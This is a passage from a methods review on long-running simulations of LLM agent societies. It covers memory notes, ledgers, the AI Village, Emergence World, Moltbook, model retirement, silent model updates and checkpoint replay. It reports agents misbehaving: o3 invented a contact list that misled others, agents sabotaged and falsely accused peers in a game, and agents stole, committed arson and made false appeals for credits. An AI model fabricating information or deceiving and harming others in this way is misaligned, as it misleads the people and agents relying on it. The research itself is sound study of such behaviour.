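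**An agent can add notes without rewriting them.** Yan and colleagues' agent writes a short conclusion after each step and never edits the earlier ones. At 50 tokens per round, these notes would reach 50,000 tokens by the end of the running example, and the ten agents would read 250 million tokens in total. The notes suit prompt caching, but the total number of tokens read still grows with the square of the number of rounds. Yan and colleagues tested only four steps.

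Notes that never change also preserve mistakes. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, the agent noted after the first step that it could not determine which of two film directors had died first. It repeated this in the next two notes and got the answer wrong, although the same system without compressed notes got it right. A false accusation could persist in the same way in a simulated society. Agents should therefore be able to add a correction that names the note it replaces.

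**Software can keep a ledger.** Ordinary code can record exactly what each agent contributed in each round, and add totals or the order of events in a quarrel to the prompt. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses a resource game with 20 agents. In one condition, each agent sees how often its neighbors' past declarations matched what they then did. A ledger records who defected first but leaves out apologies, excuses and promises unless the software can recognize them.

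A ledger can change behavior as well. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had agents repeatedly choose routes through a congested network. Agents that read a cumulative table played more steadily than those that read the full conversation, and came closer to the game's equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching alone. In a public goods game with a known last round, moving closer to equilibrium would mean contributing less. An exact public ledger also gives the agents better memories than most human groups have, so it belongs in the description of the experiment.

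It matters who keeps the record of what agents have learned. When Liu asked the agents to write their notes as a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, their scores did not improve, because they still had only the previous note and one life to draw on. Agents may also fail to use an accurate list. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents whose summaries included a record of past actions still repeated themselves in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

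Min and Chen use a second model to check each summary and remove every entry that has no source in the new events or the previous summary. This takes one extra request per summary and made the agents succeed more consistently. The check can't restore what the summarizer left out, and it doesn't remove errors carried over from the previous summary, because that summary counts as a source.

The experimenter can regularly quiz agents on past events and check their answers against the record. Liu graded notes in much the same way, using multiple-choice questions that included the option "the note does not say" to separate missing facts from wrong ones. The questions should cover ordinary rounds as well as defections, ask who acted first, and include a few events that never happened, to catch invented memories.

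If each of the ten agents answers ten questions in one call every 50 rounds, the quizzes add 200 calls and about 1.4 million tokens to the running example. The answers must stay out of the agents' memories, since a question about an old defection would remind everyone of it. Plotting correct answers against the age of the event gives an estimate of r for that society, and comparing answers between agents shows which quarrels they remember differently. Agents with good scores may still not use what they know. In a quarter of Chen and colleagues' runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call even though its prompt still contained that call word for word.

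## Agents that run for weeks or months in real time

Experimenters can also run agents in real time. The agents keep their memories, accounts and files from one day to the next. If a donor takes three days to answer an email, the agents wait three days, and no narrator has to invent what happened in between. The drawback is that a year of data takes a year to collect, so few experimenters can repeat a run that long.

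### What carries over between sessions

Continuity over months depends on what the software stores. It has to preserve the agent's memory, files, passwords and money, as well as the world's record of messages, debts and unfinished business. The agent's state and the world's record have to stay consistent, because an agent that has lost its note about a debt behaves just like one that has decided not to pay.

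In the AI Village, a group of agents has pursued real-world goals every weekday since April 1, 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, an email account and a place to store code, and all of them share a group chat. Binksmith (2026) explains in *How the AI Village works* that a session ends after about 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, when the software prompts the agent to write down everything it wants to remember. The software adds this note to the agent's memory and starts a new session, whose prompt contains the instructions, the memory and the latest events. When the memory gets too long, the agent rewrites it, and the software rejects a drastically shorter version.

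This is a rolling summary, with the weaknesses described above. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes drops from its memory the fact that it has a Twitter account and never posts again. Agents that notice a gap can ask another model to search the full transcript. A rewrite can also change a note's meaning. According to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had listed some online discussions to avoid because the agents there were talking in circles. When it shortened its memory, this advice became a warning about a threat to its sanity.

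Running agents for only part of the day limits the cost. In June 2026, the Village cost about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week, or at most about $8 per agent-hour. Running them around the clock would cost about $84,000 a month at the same rate. But on the 20-hour schedule, the agents were inactive for 88% of the week, and a message that arrived on Friday at 2 p.m. went unanswered for 68 hours. All the agents stopped together, so none gained an advantage over the others, but people outside the Village had to deal with very slow partners.

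### Coordination in the AI Village

AI Digest, the group that runs the Village, has repeatedly added agents and hours. The last column of the table multiplies the two.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | 200 to 250 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | more than 300 |
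| Second half of 2026 | 27 | 8 | 1,080 |

One week on the latest schedule contains as many agent-hours as 27 weeks did in spring 2025. Humans can participate in a second, smaller Village with 11 agents.

*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) counts 16 goals between April and December 2025, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. The agents raised money for charity, organized an event in a park, sold merchandise and debated each other. The organizers now usually set a new goal every Monday. Some goals are collaborative, others are competitive, and in some weeks the agents choose their own.

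The group chat both helped and hurt coordination. While the agents were planning the event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The others believed the list existed, and every agent lost more than eight hours as a result. In a contest to complete as many computer games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone, even though they were supposed to be rivals. When the organizers repeated this goal without a shared chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. This is one of the few cases in which the organizers reran a goal to test an explanation.

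The agents also helped each other in 2025 while competing to sell the most merchandise. In 2026, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* (2026), they sometimes agreed to collaborate and sometimes committed to competing, and the organizers do not know why. The models, the number of agents, the daily hours and the rules for human participation had all changed by then, so the difference is not evidence that newer models are less cooperative.

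Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a failure of trust among agents building a video game. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the project by hiding a reference to an egg in the code. One agent, DeepSeek, mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a secret message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also voted out another agent, Claude Code, after a technical fault. An organizer confirmed the fault the next day, but the others let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". In a long experiment, that entry could damage Claude Code's reputation well after the game.

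It is hard to tell how much of this behavior comes from the models because, as Tekofsky points out, the Village has one instance of each model, with one history. Gemini 2.5, for example, filled its memory with reports of software errors and then blamed new misclicks on bugs. A fresh copy might never have developed the habit. The organizers ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in different agent software for four months and noticed no major difference. But they were comparing competence, which is little evidence of whether the two copies treated other agents alike.

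### Two fundraisers

In spring 2025, four agents raised $1,984 for charity in 38 days. When the organizers repeated the goal in 2026 with more capable models and a similar number of hours, the agents raised $510. This could look like a decline in the agents' ability to work together, but several other things had changed:

- In 2025, human viewers could write in the group chat. They helped the agents and gave most of the money. By 2026 the chat was closed to them.
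- A fundraiser run by AI agents was no longer a novelty.
- The 2026 agents had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.
- In her account of the recent fundraiser, Kozobarich adds that agents were not allowed to contact strangers unprompted, and that they put more effort into proving the campaign was genuine than into reaching donors.

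AI Village calls the project a field experiment that it cannot neatly repeat, because the first AI-run fundraiser has already happened. Rerunning the 2025 models without the 2025 audience wouldn't help much. A better comparison would run two matched groups in the same weeks, with human viewers in only one group's chat. The organizers already have an open and a closed Village, but they would need to give both the same models and goal.

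### Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues ran their groups side by side in five worlds with the same ten roles, rules and starting resources. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents constantly lose energy, need credits to restore it, and die when it reaches zero. They can give credits away, steal them, or vote on new laws at the town hall. In the table, crimes are punches, thefts and arson. False appeals are requests for credits by agents who said they had none when records showed they did.

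| Model | Alive after 15 days, own world | False appeals, own world | Crimes per 100 actions, own world | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 18 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted or coordinated, and also died. The agents in the Claude world cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor, and committed no crimes. They also made the most false appeals, although they had far more time than the Grok agents. In the mixed world, three of the ten agents survived.

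These results come from one published run per condition. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times with the same broad outcome, but they report neither the number of runs nor the other runs' results, so readers can't tell how much the figures vary. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the breakdown by Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. The difference may come from different runs or different ways of counting.

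Grok agents committed crimes a tenth as often in the mixed world as among themselves. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the law-abiding majority and argue that an agent's behavior depends partly on the agents around it. They may well be right, but only three agents in the mixed world ran on Grok, so their roles differed on average from those of the ten in the Grok world. The Grok world's rate also covers only its four violent days. Comparing the same three roles over the same days would be fairer.

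The smaller differences mean less. Claude's increase came from three crimes by a single agent. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had crime rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much wider spread than the gap between Gemini's two averages.

The instructions may also have encouraged violence. Agents were told that violence was criminal, but also that they could raise their "influence", one of four needs they had to maintain, by punching or intimidating others. All five worlds had the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the differences between worlds. However, they make the crime counts a poor guide to how violent the models would be in another setting.

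### AIvilization

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a public deployment with controlled experiments. Its simulated society opened to the public in late August 2025 and has had tens of thousands of agents. Each agent eats, sleeps, studies, works, manufactures goods and trades. Human users can set an agent's long-term goal, give it short commands or chat with it.

The deployment produced 555,402 five-minute price records, but they provide little direct evidence about cooperation because agents trade with a central pool rather than with each other. A good's price rises when agents buy it from the pool and falls when they sell it. Among 11,856 employed agents, education and wealth had a rank correlation of 0.65. Fan and colleagues point out that they built this link into the rules by requiring more education for better jobs.

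Human steering makes the agents' behavior harder to interpret. To measure its effect, Fan and colleagues compared successive versions of each agent's written self-description. The average difference between versions was about 0.76. Versions differed by 0.003 more when a user had sent a message in between than when none had, and by 0.008 more when users had sent eight or more. This suggests that users had little immediate effect on how agents described themselves, but the study didn't measure whether users changed how agents treated each other.

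In the controlled experiments, the researchers gave the full planning system to 80 agents and each of two simplified versions to another 80. On a task that combined manufacturing with staying healthy, agents with the full system reached an average education score of 20.9, compared with 6.4 and 4.1 for the simplified versions. On a task that combined earning money with studying, one simplified version did better than the full system, at 158 to 125. The researchers didn't ask agents to help each other in any of the four tasks, so the experiments can't explain social patterns in the deployment. Fan and colleagues describe replication with different random seeds as a next step. If the 80 agents in a batch shared markets, their results were not independent.

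### Platforms for agents only

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, is far larger, with more than 1.5 million reported agent sign-ups by February 2, 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which cites this figure, warns that the platform's newness and rapid growth raise questions about the validity of its data. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them on others, but they showed little emotional reciprocity and rarely held real dialogues.

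Two other studies also found little reciprocity. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that mutual ties were rarer than expected by chance. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes engagement as fast but shallow, with much duplicated text. *Governance by Design* (2026) cautions that the platform's feed algorithm may inflate the apparent amount of contact.

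Moltbook is therefore better evidence about norms than about reciprocal cooperation. The lack of reciprocity may also be due more to the platform than to the agents. With so many agents on the platform, two that meet once may never meet again, so neither has much reason to return a favor.

### What a single long run can show

Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. If an outcome occurs in the only run of an experiment, a 95% confidence interval for its probability extends from 2.5% to 100%. Comparisons between single runs are just as unreliable. Suppose societies of two different models each have a 50% chance of collapsing. If an experimenter runs each society once, there is a 50% chance that only one will collapse, which would look like a difference between the models.

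Even so, long deployments can reveal failures that a simulation's designer would not have thought to include, such as the imaginary egg message. They also show how long social processes take. If real agents lose more than eight hours of work to a false belief, a simulation in which agents drop every false rumor after one step probably has them correct themselves too quickly. Researchers should report these durations in decisions or running hours, because eight hours of work took four weekdays in spring 2025 but takes one on the Village's latest schedule.

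Causes are much harder to identify. The Village's organizers send one to four steering messages in a typical week, and they have changed the prompts, schedule and models during the project. Emergence World uses live news and weather, so agents in a repeat run another month would receive different information unless the experimenter switched these feeds off or replayed them. Some patterns may also be due to chance. Huxiu notes that certain group behaviors have disappeared or reversed when researchers reran simulations.

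One reply is that a deployment only has to suggest hypotheses, which replicated shorter runs can then test. The repeated games contest followed this approach. MATS's *AI Village* research program invites participants to run their own versions of the Village to test specific hypotheses. For example, to study the false contact list, a researcher could plant one false claim in each of 20 week-long runs and let agents search the full transcript in only half of the runs. Researchers can first look for similar incidents in the Village's transcripts, which cover more than a year and are available on request.

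Shorter runs may be enough to study some outcomes. Akkil and colleagues report that their worlds had clearly diverged within the first week. If so, researchers would learn more about the likely outcome from two seven-day runs than from one 15-day run, for about the same money. But short runs normally start with fresh agents, and some behavior may depend on months of accumulated memories. To study that behavior in short runs, researchers would have to start each run with a copy of those memories.

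### Counting decisions instead of days

Months of real time can contain few decisions about cooperation. In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each used an AI agent for four weeks. Huxiu reports that the agents looked for people their owners might want to meet, contacted those people's agents and suggested meetings. They also posted on their own forum and drafted a charter for it. They processed 17.5 billion tokens, about 2.6 million per agent per day, or ten times the average for a full run of the running example. Yet they suggested only 572 meetings, or about five per agent, and both owners accepted 147 of them.

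The table compares this with other runs, including *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long-horizon collaboration whose illustrated tasks last 6 to 15 rounds.

| Run | Length | What the table counts | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World, Claude agents | 15 days | Votes | 33 |
| Emergence World, Claude agents | 15 days | Credits given to others | 12 |
| California experiment | 4 weeks | Suggested meetings | 5 |
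| California experiment | 4 weeks | Public forum posts | 2 |
| *AgentWorld*, supply-chain task | 15 rounds | Transfers of goods | 3 |
| Energy Society | 30 rounds | Choices to donate, work or do nothing | up to 30 |

These counts show that an agent may get no more chances to cooperate in 15 days of real time than in a simple 30-round game. The counts are not equivalent, though, because a vote may require no sacrifice, while a gift of credits could save a life. Claude agents in the mixed world took about 4,000 actions each. If those in the Claude world were equally active, votes made up less than 1% of their actions.

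Repeated interactions between the same two agents are even rarer. The Claude agents gave away about 122 credits in total, and ten agents form 90 pairs of giver and receiver. If each gift was one credit, each agent gave to each other agent an average of 1.4 times in 15 days. That leaves agents little opportunity to repay a favor, and even less to stop helping one that never repays.

Reports on long runs should state the number of cooperative decisions per agent, along with calendar time and total actions. A cooperative decision is any occasion on which an agent could help or harm another, including those it let pass. An agent that gets one request for help a week would need 19 years to make as many decisions as each agent makes in the running example. Missed occasions are hard to find in an open world, because an agent that never thinks of helping leaves no record of a choice. Researchers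 can start with events that clearly call for a response, such as a request for credits or a proposal to divide up work, and record who responded. They should also report the number of decisions per pair and how often the agent could have known about the other's past behavior.

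## Model changes during a long experiment

An experiment that runs for a year in real time may outlast the model its agents run on. Shorter runs have the same problem if the experimenter pauses them or repeats them months later. The model behind an agent can change in four ways:

- The company retires the model on an announced date, and the experimenter has to choose a replacement.
- The experimenter requests a general name such as "gpt-4o", and the company points that name to a newer version.
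- The experimenter requests a fixed version, but its behavior changes without any announcement.
- The model stays the same, but the company changes the software around it, such as settings, tools or hidden instructions.

### The retirement record of 2026

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected the retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then searched public code for changes that moved away from those models. The dates in the table below come directly from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's change log. Each model's age is counted from the date in its version name or, for Gemini, from its release.

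| Model | End of service | Notice | Age at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | January 5, 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | March 9, 2026 | 11 days | under 4 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | April 20, 2026 | 60 days | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | June 15, 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | same day | 8 weeks |
| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | 184 days | 18 months |
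| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | January 14, 2027 | 92 days | 29 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and now rarely gives much more. Kim reports that all Claude 3 models retired between October 2025 and April 2026 had 60 to 114 days' notice, but Opus 3 had 189. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it gave GPT-4o only three months. In April 2026, it announced that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models would shut down on October 23. By November, it no longer listed them as upcoming shutdowns.

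Kim cites trackers that put the typical lifetime of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The Claude models that Anthropic retired between October 2025 and November 2026 lasted longer, from 12 to 25 months. At one round per real day, the running example would take 2.7 years, longer than any of those Claude models lasted.

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. Claude Fable 5.2 will remain available until at least November 9, 2027, so an 11-month run that starts in December 2026 can finish before the model is retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026, and Anthropic could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

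Many developers miss these deadlines. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown. Only 40% of these late changes were repairs to a broken program, so many of the programs may not have been in use. In 8% of all genuine moves, the failure had been silent because the program replaced the error with a default. One such program identified every dog as a golden retriever. In a cooperation experiment, such a default could be mistaken for free riding, as badly formatted answers can.

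Some retired models may return. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again but has not promised to. OpenAI sometimes offers customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Neither policy is a safe basis for planning a long experiment.

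### When the name stays the same

A provider may answer requests for a retired model with a different model instead of returning an error. Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 8, 2026. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. A simulation using either model would keep running, and the experimenter might not notice that the agents had changed.

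The model behind a general name changes more often. Google's name for its latest Flash model pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 19. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found requests that didn't specify a fixed model version in 72 of 200 open-source systems.

Changes to the surrounding software can matter just as much. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. An experimenter who had set a low temperature to limit accidental defections could see more of them after updating. In September, Google replaced the file tools of its Antigravity agent with one that edits selected lines instead of rewriting whole files, which could change how an agent maintains its notes. Google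 shut down the old version 18 days later.

Companies may also change hidden instructions or filters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't separate the effects of these components from those of the language model.

### The GPT-4o audit

Unannounced changes to the model behind a fixed name are harder to establish. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Zewen Liu, 2026) reports what looks like one. In the experiment, an agent running on DeepSeek-chat learned which of 11 prompting strategies to use. GPT-4o compared each answer with one produced by a standard strategy, and the software raised the chosen strategy's weight after a win and lowered it after a loss.

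The agent learned first on text tasks and then on visual tasks described in words. Liu measured how much the first stage still affected the final weights with a "coupling" coefficient:

γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖.

Here w is the list of strategy weights, and ‖w‖ is its length as a vector. A coupling of zero means that the text training left no trace. In May 2026, eight runs gave an average coupling of 1.18, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same protocol all gave exactly zero. Both batches requested the fixed version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

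Liu checked that the protocol and the requested version had not changed, and a permutation test showed that chance was a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.0001). However, both batches reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a service that passes requests on to another company. On June 27, Liu requested the same version through a different service, and average coupling returned to between 0.99 and 1.25. Coupling was strong under two rules for updating the weights, so the rule itself had not caused an earlier result of zero under one of them.

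The proxy therefore remains a possible cause, since it may have substituted another model or returned unusable answers. The exact zeros suggest a fault of this kind, because two separately trained sets of weights would almost never match exactly unless the weights had stopped changing. Liu describes the June 27 test in one passage as a replication on the official interface, but says elsewhere that no such replication was attempted.

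The audit covers only one case, in which GPT-4o was the judge rather than the agent. It shows that results under a fixed model name can reverse within about four weeks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the model. Experimenters therefore need to monitor every model in a simulation, including those that write summaries or simulate the environment.

### Eighteen months of the same questions

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tracked four GPT models for 18 months, through December 2025. The researchers repeatedly asked the models to predict the bandgaps of the same materials, using the same prompts. A material's bandgap affects how well it conducts electricity. The largest deviation from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

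Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% deviation to a change in the GPT-4o service on November 20, 2024. OpenAI has a GPT-4o version with that date in its name, so the cause may have been a new version rather than a silent change to an old one. Some of the smaller deviations may be random, since each figure is the largest of several measurements. The study measured errors about materials and not cooperation, which could vary more or less.

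### Three explanations for the same drop

Suppose Ben, one of the ten agents in the running example, moves to a new model after round 500, and the group's contributions fall. The new model may contribute less than the old one in the same situation. It may also misinterpret the old model's notes. "Watch Ana", for example, could mean that Ana is a promising partner or that she is about to defect. Or the other agents may be treating Ben as a stranger, because the experimenter told them about the replacement or because Ben's messages sound different.

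The experimenter can rule out the last explanation by looking at the first round after the switch. If the other agents don't know about the replacement and all ten choose at once, nobody can react to the new Ben yet, so any effect of the switch on his first choice must come from the model or the notes. Later rounds mix all three causes, because the others respond to Ben and he responds to them. One choice is very little data, so the experimenter would need to repeat the first round many times from the same saved state.

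### Keeping the model fixed

The most reliable way to prevent a switch is to keep a local copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. No company can then retire or update it during the run. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when the copy was downloaded, because the public version may change or disappear. They also note that hardware, software versions and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, can still change a model's behavior. A change during the run could therefore still come from a new graphics driver, for example, though not from new weights. Using a local copy also limits the experiment to models that researchers can download and run on their own computers.

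For a commercial model, the closest equivalent is a fixed version name. Unlike a general name, it isn't routinely reassigned to newer versions, but the company can still retire the model, reroute requests or make changes without notice. Experimenters should log both the model name they requested and, where the company provides it, the name returned with each answer. OpenAI's API also gives the shutdown date of any model scheduled for retirement, so the software can check before the first round whether that date falls before the planned end of the run.

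### Repeating a standard test

An experimenter can detect changes in the model by giving it the same set of invented situations throughout the run. For the public goods game, these could be 20 fixed histories, each with a question about how much to contribute. As with the memory quizzes, the software keeps the answers out of the agents' memories. If the answers change while the prompts and settings stay the same, the model or the service has probably changed. If the society changes but the answers don't, the cause is more likely to be the society's own history, although the 20 situations may not test the relevant behavior.

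A test with twenty situations and ten answers to each takes 200 calls. If about 80% of the answers are cooperative, the difference between two tests has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, so the test would miss small shifts. At 5,000 tokens per prompt, each test takes a million tokens. Repeating it every 50 rounds would add about 20 million tokens to the running example, compared with 50 million for the whole run with a ten-round history window.

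Sending the test through a second service helps locate a fault. If the answers change on only one service, that service is the likely cause. A local open-weight model can serve as another control, since a change in its answers would point to the experimenter's own software.

### Replacing agents one at a time

If a model must be replaced during the experiment, the experimenter can switch the agents one at a time. With 60 days' notice, ten agents can switch six days apart, in random order. This helps distinguish an effect of the new model, which should follow each agent's own switch, from an outside event such as a server fault, which would affect all the agents on the same day.

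Staggering the replacements works less well when agents strongly influence each other. If the first replacement starts a quarrel, the other nine agents are no longer an undisturbed comparison group. To measure how agents react to strangers, the experimenter can announce some replacements without changing the model and change some models without an announcement. Staggering alone can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of how it reads the old notes.

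### Running the old and new models in parallel

To separate the effects of a model change from other changes in the simulated society, the experimenter can save the society before the old model retires and start several branches from that checkpoint, some with the old model and some with the new one. OpenAI similarly suggests that developers run typical requests on both models before switching.

The figures in this example are invented. Five of the ten agents are due for replacement after round 500, and the group contributed 84% of its coins in the previous 20 rounds. The experimenter runs each branch ten times for 20 rounds. In some branches, the five agents read neutral notes that a third model wrote from the full record.

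| Model for the five agents | Notes they read | Others told of a replacement? | Average contribution (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old model's notes | No | 79% |
| Old | Old model's notes | Yes | 72% |
| Old | Neutral notes | Yes | 71% |
| New | Neutral notes | Yes | 68% |
| New | Old model's notes | Yes | 55% |

Contributions fell by 29 points, from 84% to 55%, after the model change. They would have fallen by 5 points without any replacement, and the announcement alone lowered them by another 7, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the new model's effect. The remaining 17 points are the difference between the two models when both read the old notes. With neutral notes, the difference is only 3 points, so most of it depends on how the new model reads its predecessor's notes.

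Some of these differences could be noise. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two branches has a standard error of about 3.6. The 3-point gap could then easily be due to chance, and the 7-point effect of the announcement would be borderline. All the branches also share one history, so the same switch after round 200 might have different effects.

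The five branches need 10,000 agent decisions in total, as many as the entire running example. An overlap is also possible only while the old model is available, which for Claude Opus 4.5 is until January 22, 2027. After a silent change, an overlap is impossible unless the company restores the old version.

### Studying societies whose models change

Keeping models fixed may make an experiment less realistic if the aim is to learn how deployed agents cooperate. People's agents will change models as companies release new ones, much as the AI Village's roster has. An experimenter who wants to know whether trust and agreements survive such updates would need to change models during the experiment.

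The replacements should then match the models developers usually choose. In Kim's data, only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different company, and most developers who stayed with the same company chose the successor it recommended. A shutdown affects everyone who uses the model, so many agents may change at once. Replacing them one at a time would make the effects of each replacement easier to separate but could miss the disruption of a simultaneous change.

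The results would then describe a society under a particular update policy, not the cooperativeness of any one model. Michaelov and colleagues similarly accept studies of a commercial system as a whole if researchers can identify the version and do not claim to know why it behaves as it does. The experimenter still needs to log every change and run several societies that switch at different times, because a single society in which every agent switches on the same day provides only one before-and-after comparison.

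## Saving, branching and replaying agent societies

An experimenter who compares an old and a new model starting at round 500 needs every branch to start from the same society. The checkpoint must therefore include more than the agents' memories. An incomplete checkpoint will usually still load and run, but the missing part may change what the agents do next.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
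|---|---|
| World state, such as balances, rules and who follows whom | Debts disappear, or agents stop hearing from old partners |
| Each agent's prompt, memory and recent conversations | An agent treats a longtime partner as a stranger |
| Messages not yet delivered | An apology never arrives, and the other agent retaliates |
| The clock and the list of scheduled events | A loan comes due too early or not at all |
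| The state of the random number generator | One branch has a drought and another doesn't |
| The model version and its settings | A different model looks like a change of heart |
| The state of outside services, such as email and websites | Agents refer to messages or files that no longer exist |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. By round 800 the program has used many random numbers, so the checkpoint must include the generator's current state as well as the original seed. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for simulated people in software tests: model, prompt, policy, memory and seed.

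### Restoring an earlier round

Resuming means loading a checkpoint and continuing with nothing changed, for instance after a server failure, while branching usually involves a change. Replaying can recreate an earlier round without a checkpoint from that round, because the software starts again from round 1 and uses the recorded actions instead of calling the model.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, create branches by replay. Their simulation platform records every agent's action at every step. To branch at a chosen step, the software does the following:

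1. It rebuilds the population and the starting environment from the original files and seed.
2. It goes through the earlier steps in order, triggering each step's scheduled events and applying the recorded actions.
3. It adds these actions to the agents' memories, which by default hold each agent's own last eight actions.
4. At the branching step, it starts calling the model again.

In their example, a study of how opinions spread, the original run has eight steps. Two branches reuse its first four, and one of them adds a media campaign at step 5. Each branch needs model calls only for steps 5 to 8.

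Because the memories contain only recorded actions, the software can rebuild them exactly. If agents also write summaries or private notes, the software has to record and replay those texts too, since a model summarizing the same rounds again would probably write something different. In SocioVerse2, a branch can add an event or an announcement, but changing the agents or their model creates a new "version" that inherits no history. Comparing how two models continue from round 500 would therefore require a different system.

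*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the running program instead. It lets emergency planners simulate a stadium evacuation with 12,278 agents. After every round, the software stores each agent's position, destination, prompt history and group messages, along with any threats, obstacles and exits. A planner can return to an earlier round, change something and continue from there.

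To run quickly, the program keeps its navigation maps, list of exits and staff positions in variables shared by all simulations. This state was easy to overlook, but the software has to save it separately and restore it whenever a user switches simulations. Otherwise, agents in one simulation could head for an exit that exists only in another.

Loading a saved state lets the experimenter resume at round 800 immediately, while replaying means rerunning the first 799 rounds, though with no new model calls. Replay also exposes missing state. If the replayed balances differ from the recorded ones, the record must be incomplete or the software must have changed.

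### The same past can lead to different futures

Replay reproduces the recorded run because the software reuses the model's saved answers. Once the software calls the model again, the output can differ, even with the same prompt.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in teams of agents working on web tasks. They collected 536 failed runs and recorded every answer from the models and tools. They then replayed each run up to the step where it went wrong and let the agents continue from there. The software compared each new request with the recorded one and stopped at the first mismatch.

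Every replayed step matched the original, but the same failure recurred in only 81% of attempts. Rerunning the tasks from the beginning reproduced it in 68%. Replay's advantage grew as it covered more of the run, from 10 percentage points for two or three replayed steps to 26 points for nine or more. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, so the percentages are approximate.

Answers varied even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. In one case, three attempts with identical histories produced three different answers. In another, an outside service responded differently. Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because there had been too many requests.

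This variation makes branches useful for studying single events. Suppose an agent defects in round 400 of the running example and cooperation then collapses. The experimenter can restore the society to its state just before that decision and run the round 20 times. If the agent defects in 18 of those runs, its history had made defection likely, with a probability of roughly 68% to 99% (95% confidence interval). If it defects in only one, the collapse probably began with an unlikely random draw.

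### Ten runs of one society

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a society of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point to learn which features would recur. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages and join group workspaces. Each had a persona, a fixed description of its character, and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task. The software woke them when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity.

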